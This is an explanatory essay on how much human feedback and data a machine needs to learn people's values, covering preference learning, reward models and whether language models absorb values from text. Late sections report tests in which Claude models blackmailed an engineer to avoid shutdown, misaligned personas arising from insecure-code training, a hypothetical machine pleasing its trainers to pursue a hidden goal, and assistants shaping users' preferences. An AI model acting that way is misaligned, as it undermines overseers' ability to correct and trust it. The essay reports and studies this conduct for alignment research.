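Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, measured how large this saving could be for a much narrower problem, that of learning which answers from a language model a given user prefers. They assume that all users judge answers by the same few *base reward functions* and differ only in how much weight they give each one:

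r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹φ¹(x, y) + λ_i²φ²(x, y) + … + λ_i^J φ^J(x, y).

Here r_i(x, y) is how much user i values answer y to question x, each φ is a base function shared by all users, and the λs are user i's weights. One base function might measure an answer's formality and another its length. The learner works out the base functions from many people's choices between pairs of answers. A new user then needs to make only enough choices to determine J weights.

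In their tests, a model trained on one user's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. With shared base functions, the learner could estimate a new user's weights using 10 to 20 comparisons. Fifteen comparisons selected to reduce the learner's uncertainty were as useful as more than 40 selected at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the number of base functions and found that the gains levelled off beyond six. The experiment is too limited to show that people's preferences vary in only about six important ways. The learner had only 40 choices from each user, and with a fixed number of choices, every extra weight makes the others harder to estimate, so the gains would level off at some point even if people differed in many more ways. A separate analysis that did not rely on the limit of 40 found a similar cut-off, but it used the same simulated users.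 GPT-4o, a language model, made their choices based on profiles of 1,500 real people from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions of language models' answers. Those choices may well vary less than the ones the real people would have made.

Participants in the real PRISM data had not judged the same answers to the same questions, so the learner could not distinguish disagreement between two people from differences in what they had seen. The researchers therefore used a simulated version in which 50 users judge each pair of answers, giving about 110,000 judgements in all. Sharing thus shifts much of the data requirement from the individual to the group, whose members must supply overlapping judgements.

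Shenfeld and colleagues ran a smaller test with 28 real volunteers, although their breakdown of results covers 25. The system learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteer then made 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a tailored one. Volunteers preferred the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some preferred it almost every time, while others had little preference. All the volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, and the base functions came from simulated users who differed only in traits such as whether they liked formal, funny or concise answers. The result is good evidence that a few questions can reveal someone's taste in style, but it provides very little evidence about how many would reveal what that person wants from a career or family.

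Like feature matching, the method cannot learn that a farmer cares about something if none of its base functions measures it, whatever answers he gives. The learner can work with less data from each person only if the group that supplied the base functions was varied enough to include people like that person.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for sequences of actions. Given a list of named values, its method learns what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each agent gives it. The method was tested in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the second, the values were correlated, which made the agents' weights harder to learn. If the fastest road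 is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it could care about either. A learner needs to observe her on trips where the fastest road is not the most comfortable, so Wehner's demand for varied contexts applies even when everyone agrees on what the values mean.

### Studies that return to the same people

Several recent studies have collected data from the same people more than once, though none of the three described here recorded their everyday behaviour away from a screen. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to PRISM participants to test language models fitted to the preferences they had expressed earlier. Each person talked to four models, only some of them personalised, and then ranked and rated the conversations. This design can test whether old data still serve the person who supplied them, but it records her at only two points and provides nothing about her life in between.

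Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models personalised their advice using either earlier conversations or an initial survey. Several aspects of how people dealt with the models changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Some of the change recorded in a panel built from conversations with AI systems will therefore come from people getting used to the system.

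*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) collected and released the most detailed of the three, a panel of 160 people. Over 13 weeks, they completed seven surveys, in which they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. The panel contains 83,024 ratings, or about 520 per person.

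Li and colleagues count an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5% of 470 events did so. The share rises to 70% with a threshold of one point and falls to under 7% with a threshold of four. The count includes any movement that would have happened without the event, since people don't give exactly the same rating twice. The released data include reports of plans that fell through, which other researchers could use as a comparison.

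Even this panel lacks most of what Steinhardt and Evans asked for. It records people's reported preferences rather than their actions, and thirteen weeks is too short to follow someone through a degree or a career. All but one of the 160 participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so the panel falls well short of Wehner's demand for many kinds of people.

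To protect participants' privacy, Li and colleagues published their ages, jobs and education only as totals for the whole group, and removed identifying details from their written comments. As a result, an outside researcher cannot check, for example, whether married participants' preferences changed more than those of single participants. More detailed records of a person's life make that person easier to identify, and a record complete enough to include the exam and the internship would also include illnesses, debts and information about other people who never agreed to take part.

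Longer records help little unless the learner can interpret them. Li and colleagues used their panel to help set up a test with simulated users, each with six months of conversations. An event such as a promotion changes a user's preference, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. The models must then choose, from five replies, the one that suits the user's current preference. On 200 of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 28.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%, and neither did better when given only the relevant conversations. The scores are low partly because the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer without the history. The "correct" answers also come from an AI generator, although a majority of human annotators agreed with it on 87% of a sample of 60. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user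 stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

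## The view that people should be asked and not only watched

In the HorizonBench test, language models did better when the simulated user explicitly said how her preference had changed. Results like this support the view that a learner gains more from an hour of a person's answers, corrections and lessons than from an hour of her recorded behaviour.

Asking also lets the learner find out about choices that ordinary life doesn't offer. A few questions might show whether the woman goes to the cafe for the coffee, the quiet or the warmth, while watching her eat more lunches in the same two places would not. The learner could ask, for instance, whether she would rather have bad coffee in a quiet room or good coffee in a noisy one. A learner that only watches has to wait until she happens to face that choice.

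### Preference comparisons

In a *preference comparison*, a person judges which of two outcomes is better. The usual model of her answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Here r(A) is the reward of outcome A. The formula is noisy rationality with only two options, with β included in the scale of r. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding five units to every outcome's reward doesn't change the predictions.

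A *reward model* is a network that learns r from many such answers. For each comparison, the formula gives the probability P of the answer the person gave, and training adjusts the network to minimize the total of −ln P. If the network scores the cafe one unit higher than the park, an answer of "cafe" adds 0.31 to that total and an answer of "park" adds 1.31, so training adjusts the network more in response to the unexpected answer.

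Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how much a machine could learn from a few hundred human answers. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for anyone to score by hand, so they ran three processes at the same time. The machine practised a task and received the reward that the current reward model predicted. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips from that practice and picked the better one. The reward model trained on all their answers so far. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the practice.

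In the human version of the experiment, people made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, which comes to between 35 minutes and an hour at three to five seconds per answer. No experiment needed more than about five hours of human time, and this was enough to learn most of the robotics tasks and Atari games without access to the true score. About an hour of answers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function. People can recognise a good backflip, but demonstrations would not have helped much because people find it difficult to steer a robot whose body is unlike their own.

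Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley-Terry formula only by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a person comparing two clips whose rewards differ by ten units picks the worse one only once in 22,000 times, so one careless click would badly distort the reward model. With random answers allowed for, the assumed chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5%.

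They also found that comparing short clips took people hardly longer than comparing single moments, and taught the reward model significantly more. The lunch example suggests one reason. With a preference of one unit, the learner needed about 27 lunches to reach odds of 20 to 1. Suppose the learner instead asks the woman whether she would rather spend a week's lunches in the cafe or the park. If the values of the five lunches add up, her preference is five units, and she says "cafe" more than 99% of the time. Each answer then yields about 0.65 nats on average, so five answers are enough to reach the same odds.

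This calculation makes the method look slightly better than it is. It assumes that she is as consistent about imaginary weeks as about real lunches, and that her answers are independent. A person who hears the same question five times will probably repeat herself, so the learner has to ask five different questions. Choosing good questions is also difficult. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

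### Feedback as a choice among options

People give away information about their wants in many other ways. They push a robot aside, switch it off or tell it what to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, so that one formula covers them:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))).

C is the set of options the person had, c is the one she chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into something the robot might do, because a reward function can score a robot's route but not a person's shove or sentence. For a person who never makes mistakes, the formula reduces to simple inequalities.

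| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | Her pick is at least as good as the other route |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | Her route is at least as good as every other |
| Pushes the robot as it moves | Push it differently | The route bent to fit her push is at least as good as the route any other push would give |
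| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there is at least as good as carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction | Routes that fit her words are on average at least as good as those that fit any other words |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. The person may care about keeping the robot off the rug, keeping the rug clean and getting the robot to its goal. If she prefers a route around the rug to a route across it, the learner can discard every reward function that favours walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug rules out more, because some of the other routes she could have shown miss the goal and some graze the rug. The learner can therefore also discard reward functions that penalise reaching the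 goal or reward a dirty rug. A push rules out much the same reward functions as the demonstration but, like the comparison between two routes, reveals nothing about the goal.

One demonstration can be worth several comparisons, so asking is not always better than watching. But the demonstration is worth that much only if the person was choosing among all those routes. In a comparison, the learner knows what she turned down because it showed her both options, while in a demonstration it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward. Similarly, a learner that assumes the woman could have pressed the off switch will take her inaction as approval, even if she was asleep.

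The formula also applies to evidence that nobody meant to give. Shoes in a neat row by the front door suggest that somebody lined them up, and a robot could infer that it shouldn't kick them about. Asking and watching are therefore less distinct than the debate suggests, and a learner can combine both kinds of evidence in one calculation. It needs a value of β for each kind, since people may be more careful with an off switch than with a survey.

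### Stepping in only when surprised

Demonstrations and comparisons take up a person's time even when the machine would act correctly without them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyses an arrangement in which the machine performs a series of tasks and the person demonstrates only when its behaviour surprises her.

They split the reward in each task into two parts. The machine is given the part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking the car, but not the part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers or concern for her health and finances. A car given only the first part might park accurately but block other cars in. Before each task, the machine proposes a policy. The person shows it the best policy if the proposed one would fall short by more than a tolerable loss ε, and otherwise does nothing.

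The machine keeps track of every set of weights that could still be the person's, encloses them in an ellipsoid, and acts as though the weights at its centre were correct. A surprise proves the centre wrong and shows on which side of it the truth lies. The machine discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest new one around what remains. With ten unknown weights, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least 4%. A small region around the true weights always survives, so the shrinking has to stop, and with d weights the number of surprises can never exceed

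2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

If each weight is between −1 and 1 and the tolerable loss is 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises for ten weights and about 121,000 for 100. It holds however many tasks the machine does, and in whatever order. The requirement for feature matching grew far more slowly, but feature matching only copies a person in one world. This machine has to apply her wants to new tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every method will make a number of mistakes on the order of d ln(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerable loss.

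The number of demonstrations needed falls sharply if the machine can design the tasks. It sets up an artificial world in which the person, in each state, chooses either to stay or to leave for a reference state worth zero. The machine adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, so each choice shows whether the person's own reward for that state is above or below a certain number. The machine uses this to halve the range of possible rewards each time. Seven such demonstrations narrow every reward from anywhere between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. This holds for any number of states, but only because each demonstration covers all of them. In a world of 1,000 states, seven demonstrations contain 7,000 separate decisions.

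These results support the view that interaction saves human time, as long as the person makes no mistakes. One bad demonstration could make the machine permanently discard the true weights. The person also has to inspect each proposed policy, and the theorem doesn't include the time this takes.

### A person who knows she is teaching

Ordinary IRL assumes that people behave as if they didn't know a machine was watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who helped to develop an alternative called the *assistance game*, explained it on the podcast AXRP. A person and a machine act in the same world and both pursue the person's goal, but only she knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it by interacting with her. The simplest kind of assistance game, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, is a Markov decision process with two players in which only the person sees the rewards.

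A robot that watches someone wash her face and drink coffee, and then naively adopts the reward it infers, will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot tries to maximize her reward instead, so it should have the coffee ready by the time she has washed.

Hadfield-Menell thinks a second difference matters more. People who know that a machine is learning from them behave differently in order to be informative. Suppose the woman wants her assistant to learn that she cares about quiet. She might walk past two noisy cafes to a third, although she would ordinarily settle for the nearest. If the assistant realises she is teaching it, it can learn a good deal from that one lunch, but if it takes her choice for ordinary behaviour, it will overestimate how far she likes to walk. The extra information therefore depends on both sides having the same understanding of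 what they are doing. The comparisons of Christiano and colleagues are a restricted version of this game, in which the person can only state her preferences.

Hadfield-Menell points out that teaching is limited because designers can't choose how the human player behaves, since biology, upbringing and training fix much of that, and because people can convey only so much about their goals at a time. He also doesn't claim that building today's systems as assistance games would by itself make advanced AI much safer, because such systems would have to track their uncertainty about human goals far better than current methods allow. He sees assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. They give a reason to expect that teaching should be more efficient than passive observation, but they don't provide an estimate of how many hours of teaching a machine would need.

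### What words add

The way someone phrases a request can reveal more about their preferences than what they request. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is expensive. A learner that considers only which flight she chose may conclude that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that the airline mattered to her, and she might still prefer a cheap flight if all else were equal.

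Their model assumes that a speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe what she wants in general. The probability of an utterance u, given her reward function θ and the flights on offer M, is

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ).

The first term is high for words that pick out the best flight on the list, and the second is high for words that describe her preferences whatever is on the list. The weight α sets how much she cares about today's booking compared with future ones. The learner applies Bayes' rule to this formula after each utterance, as it did with the lunches.

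To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for 813 games, which produced 2,568 utterances. In each game, one worker received a set of made-up preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and had to get a partner to book the right flight from each of several lists of three. Some players described a single flight by its price, and others tried to explain everything they wanted. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat words only as descriptions of actions.

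Because the researchers had invented the preferences, they could check the learner's answer against the right one. Nobody can do this with a person's real values. The players also had only eight numbers to convey, whereas someone describing what she wants from life may not know the answer or may lack the words for it.

### Millions of comparisons

Developers of language models now use preference comparisons on a much larger scale, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. Their reward models start as language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. Three recent studies examine how reward models perform as the number of comparisons grows, measured by agreement with votes, benchmark labels or another model's scores. None measures whether a reward model has recovered any particular person's values.

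Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, drew about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets. With more data, models of every size got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. On questions with a known correct answer, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve on any of the tests.

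On subjective preferences, more data didn't help at any model size, and performance soon levelled off or got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their models agreed with the voters on 82% of pairs when the voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, the models relied less on length, while many of the people and AI systems that supplied the test labels still favoured long answers. Correcting for length and formatting made the largest model look better than the medium one, but extra data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues don't settle why.

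A smaller experiment compared a model trained on votes from all of StackExchange with one trained only on votes from its mathematics forum. Both predicted ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers about equally well, with 63% accuracy. This suggests that models learn much more from forum votes about what a competent answer looks like than about what the voters care about. The 15 million comparisons helped least on the subjective tests, which are the most relevant to human values.

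Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public sources for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models and kept 26 million. They first trained a model on almost all of the popular existing datasets together. It averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while a model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. In a separate test, adding another 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

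Careful checking made a large difference. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs, language models labelled more pairs using the human judgements as examples, and reward models then sorted through the rest. In an early version of the project, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 of the resulting pairs outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When Liu and colleagues left out the human guidance, scores stalled at around 74 or 75, compared with 83 for the full method at the same stage.

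Each human judgement took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between 10 and 70 cents. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. These were a tiny part of the final dataset, but its quality depended on them. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the answer that was marked as better, either by labellers or by comparison with a known solution. The results are good evidence that 100,000 careful judgements can beat many millions of careless ones, but only for judging a chatbot's answers.

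Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a language model can gain from M comparisons. A system that optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model starts to exploit its errors, and the true quality of its answers falls. Aouad and colleagues therefore limit how far the system may depart from its original behaviour, by an amount K measured in nats. In their model, the gain over the original system can never exceed

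σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the quality of possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. The square root and the logarithm are there because comparisons help a system to pick the best of the answers it has information about, and the best of a larger random sample is usually only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. If p is 1% and K is not the limit, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations and a million allow 4.5.

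Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain at each size followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest model. The curve also held up reasonably well when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, all the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for people. That model has one fixed reward function by construction, which people may not have. They leave tests with human preferences to later work.

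### Answers people cannot check

A comparison is only as good as the judgement of the person making it. Christiano's contractors could see in a few seconds whether a robot was moving forwards, but judging a long answer about law or medicine is much harder. In a study by Liu and colleagues, annotators who saw only a conversation and two answers improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. Written guidance for each pair raised the improvement to 1.1 points, and adding a detailed protocol, with search engines and AI assistants to help check facts and code, raised it to 3.2 points.

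Supporters of asking can reply that this is a reason to give people better tools, and that watching has the same weakness, since a woman who is wrong about which treatment works will choose the wrong one whether or not anyone asks her. That reply is fair for facts people can look up, but it works less well for a plan that unfolds over decades, because people can't look up how they would feel about the result. Long records of behaviour at least include some of the outcomes people went on to experience.

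Amin and colleagues avoid the problem through their definition of a mistake. They say that if the person doesn't notice that a policy falls short, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This may be good enough for parking a car, where the harm from a bad policy is usually visible. But a machine that can make plans no human would think of could do serious harm that nobody noticed, and under this definition it would have made no mistake.

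### Answers that depend on the question

People's answers also vary with how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues saw this even in AI judges, when two benchmarks used the same kind of comparison but measured different things because their instructions differed. In one, the judge was told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, and in the other, only to pick the answer people would prefer. Their reward model kept improving up to about 10 million pairs on the first benchmark but peaked at 600,000 on the second, where scores depended heavily on length.

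Even a simple question can be ambiguous. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, someone who says she would rather have the vegetables may mean that they taste better or that they will keep her healthy. A million more answers to the same question would not show which she meant.

A questioner can ask for reasons, vary the wording and record exactly what she asked, while a record of everyday behaviour seldom includes the advertisements and habits that shaped each choice. Researchers can also correct for known influences. Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of length, lists, headings and bold type separately from the rest of a judgement. Labels from trained experts following guidelines hardly changed after this correction, while those from casual users and from an AI judge changed a good deal. But the correction covers only influences that researchers have thought to measure. When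 two careful wordings lead to opposite answers about, say, how much future generations matter, someone still has to decide which answer reflects what the person wants.

### Machines that change what people want

Real users change over time, but the simplest assistance game assumes that the person's goal stays the same. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, how people dealt with AI advisers shifted within five days. An assistant that has coffee ready every morning may turn an occasional coffee drinker into a daily one, and its later data will then confirm that she likes coffee. If the assistant's measure of success is her approval, it also does better when she becomes easier to please.

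Hadfield-Menell acknowledges that real situations involve changing goals and many people at once. He replies that assistance games assume continuing oversight. He says it is only in academic work that training stops before a final test. In practice, developers keep adjusting a system as their goals and the world change, and an assistance game includes those adjustments in the mathematics. A machine designed this way could detect that its user's wants had changed and adapt to them.

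Passive observation does not avoid this problem either, because a machine that learns only from records will still affect people once it starts to act. But with interaction the problem arises earlier, while the machine is still collecting evidence. Keeping up with a change is also easier than judging whether it was good. If the woman now drinks four cups a day, the assistant can ask whether she is glad of the habit, but the coffee it has already served her may have influenced her answer.

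## The view that language models have already learned most of it from text

People who label comparisons for a chatbot's reward model add to what the network has already learned from text. Some people think text already contains most of the data a machine needs to learn human values. People write about their hopes and regrets, give each other advice, and explain at length why somebody deserves praise or blame. On this view, getting the machine to use what it has learned should take little further human input.

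### A value function that anyone can question

The best-known version of this argument is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett addressed it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers had long argued that human values are too complex to write down. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story in which a man asks a genie to get his mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The man didn't say that she should survive unhurt, and a full list of everything such a wish leaves out would be very long.

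By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought this solved more than the problem of getting a machine to understand human values, since a machine that understood them might still lie about them or say nothing. People could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer close to an average person's, so he thought they could use a later model of this kind as a *human value function*, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of it. He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about good outcomes.

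One commenter, in a summary that Barnett called reasonably accurate, said that little further input would then be needed. If the model can already answer questions about human values, the instruction that points a machine at them can be as short as "ask the model what's good". Another commenter objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful machine safe. A third called the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the machine and have access to all its reasoning. Both replies seem right to me, but neither establishes how good the model's answers are.

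### How text becomes behaviour

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large collection of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes, and how people in David's position tend to behave. This resembles inference in IRL, except that nobody has to divide the story into states and actions first.

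Marks and colleagues use *persona* for any character that a model can simulate. A model learns many personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction. Developers then train the model further on conversations and feedback. This *post-training* selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. In 2021, researchers got a rudimentary assistant without post-training by placing 14 example conversations before a user's request.

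Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples can be enough. Suppose a helpful persona starts with odds of one to a million, and each example is four times as likely to come from it as from the alternatives. Ten examples then bring the odds to about even, and 14 bring them to about 268 to 1. A real network only roughly follows Bayes' rule. The calculation also works only if pretraining has already produced the right persona, because 14 conversations could not teach a model what helpfulness is.

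There is some direct evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining has formed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can strengthen one of these directions to make the model show more of that trait. In one model, OLMo-3, the directions were present after 0.22% of pretraining and remained largely effective after post-training. But the study covered only four traits, a very small part of what any person values.

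The same mechanism can select the wrong persona. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that secretly putting security holes in someone's program suggests a malicious character. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this effect, because the code suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. A small set of demonstrations can therefore change a model's behaviour far beyond the task demonstrated, and how it changes depends on the motives the examples suggest.

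### How much further input

The most detailed recent figures come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts by the AI developer Anthropic to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In one test, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and averaged its misbehaviour over three tests. They measured the size of each set in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

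| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

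The advice examples were the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They still matched the results of a set 28 times as large, and did better than either set of test-like examples on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to behave well in situations very like the tests could lower its misbehaviour score on them without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of this kind of data, because the reasons they contain matter so much.

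Claude, rather than people, wrote those 3 million tokens. It drafted the dilemmas and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of a *constitution*, Anthropic's written description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and the reasons behind them. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, put the constitution's length at 20,000 words. Anthropic uses it both in training on example answers and in reinforcement learning. Written principles can replace many individual human labels because a model can apply one principle to thousands of cases.

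These figures don't mean that 20,000 words would be enough on their own, because Claude Sonnet 4 and the model that wrote the new examples had both already been through ordinary training on human feedback. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning. No longer blackmailing anyone in three invented situations is a much lower standard than knowing what people want from their lives.

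More text can also change what a model starts with. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining data differed only in its material about AI systems. Text about AI made the models more misaligned when a prompt told them they were AI assistants, while extra text about AI behaving well made them less so. Post-training did not remove the difference. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs together reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the text people have already written therefore makes the remaining work harder.

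### Predicting a judgement and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a very capable machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting those values into the machine's preferences, and that learning to predict them was not enough. Barnett answered that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to specify a usable value function, and that this part now looked easier. He said he had never accused MIRI of believing that machines would fail to understand people.

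Anthropic's blackmail tests show that a model can identify an act as blackmail and still choose it. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model writes that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decides that its assigned goal matters more. More data about which acts count as blackmail would not have helped, because the model had already used the right word. After training on the advice, a model in the same situation considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown.

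A commenter who defended MIRI's position on Barnett's post gave a reason to expect this gap to persist. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because a mistake about human psychology is likely to come with faulty reasoning that also makes its other predictions worse. But a machine that cares less about human welfare can be just as good at astronomy. Better predictions therefore don't by themselves produce good values, and someone has to train for them specifically.

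Another commenter pointed out that developers decide what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward the machine for acting well, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs. The first commenter replied that a machine with some unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might work out that pleasing its trainers would serve that goal. It would then earn the same rewards as a machine with the intended values. Because of this possibility, no amount of approved behaviour can prove that a machine has the intended values, although this doesn't show that today's models have unrelated goals. Other commenters doubted that the distinction applies to GPT-4, for which predicting a helpful answer and giving one are nearly the same.

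The two sides also mean different things by human values. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the difficulty had always been to find concepts that would still be worth pursuing when an extremely capable machine pursued them as hard as it could, not to work out that someone should call for help when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett's evidence is good for narrow value learning, where a person can usually recognise a bad result, but much weaker for ambitious value learning, because people's everyday judgements may not cover the futures such a machine could bring about, however well a model predicts those judgements.

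### Applying IRL to the model itself

One way to study what a model's behaviour favours, rather than what it can predict, is to treat the model as the demonstrator. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward r while charging it a price τ for each nat by which it departs from its original behaviour. If training finds the best trade-off, the new probability of answer y to question x is

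P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is noisy rationality with the model's old habits built in. Turning the formula round gives the reward:

r(x, y) = τ × ln(P_new(y | x)/P_old(y | x)) + τ × ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when the learner compares two answers. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 2% to 20% and leaves another at 5%. The first answer's reward is then higher by τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ. A researcher with access to the model before and after training can calculate this without observing anyone. *Direct preference optimisation*, a common post-training method, uses the same relation in reverse. It fits the new probabilities directly to people's comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

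The calculation recovers the reward that training favoured, including its errors. If the labellers preferred long answers, the recovered reward will favour length. The calculation also assumes that training reached the best trade-off, which real training only approximates. Because it uses only behaviour, it cannot distinguish a model with the intended values from one that gives the same answers for another reason.

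### Collections of moral judgements

Before chatbots became common, researchers tried to teach models ethics from large sets of labelled situations. ETHICS, a dataset from 2021, paired short scenarios with judgements, some based on particular schools of moral thought. Delphi, a model from the same year, learned from Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined ETHICS with four other datasets. Delphi judged that killing a bear to please your child is bad, killing one to save your child is okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong.

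*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examined what such a model can learn. Training adjusts the model, much as it would a reward model, to give high probability to the answers annotators gave. At best, the model reproduces the answers the same population would have given at the time. If 60% of annotators call an act wrong and 40% call it acceptable, the best-fitting model gives those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. More annotators would make the percentages more precise, but would not show which answer a machine should act on.

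The labels also mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's answer for someone with a soy allergy drinking soy milk was "bad", which is health advice. Its answer was "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a medical concern. Even "should I do my homework?" can be about a person's desires, goals or duties. A learner that treats all these answers as evidence of the same thing will get a confused picture of what people value, however many answers it has.

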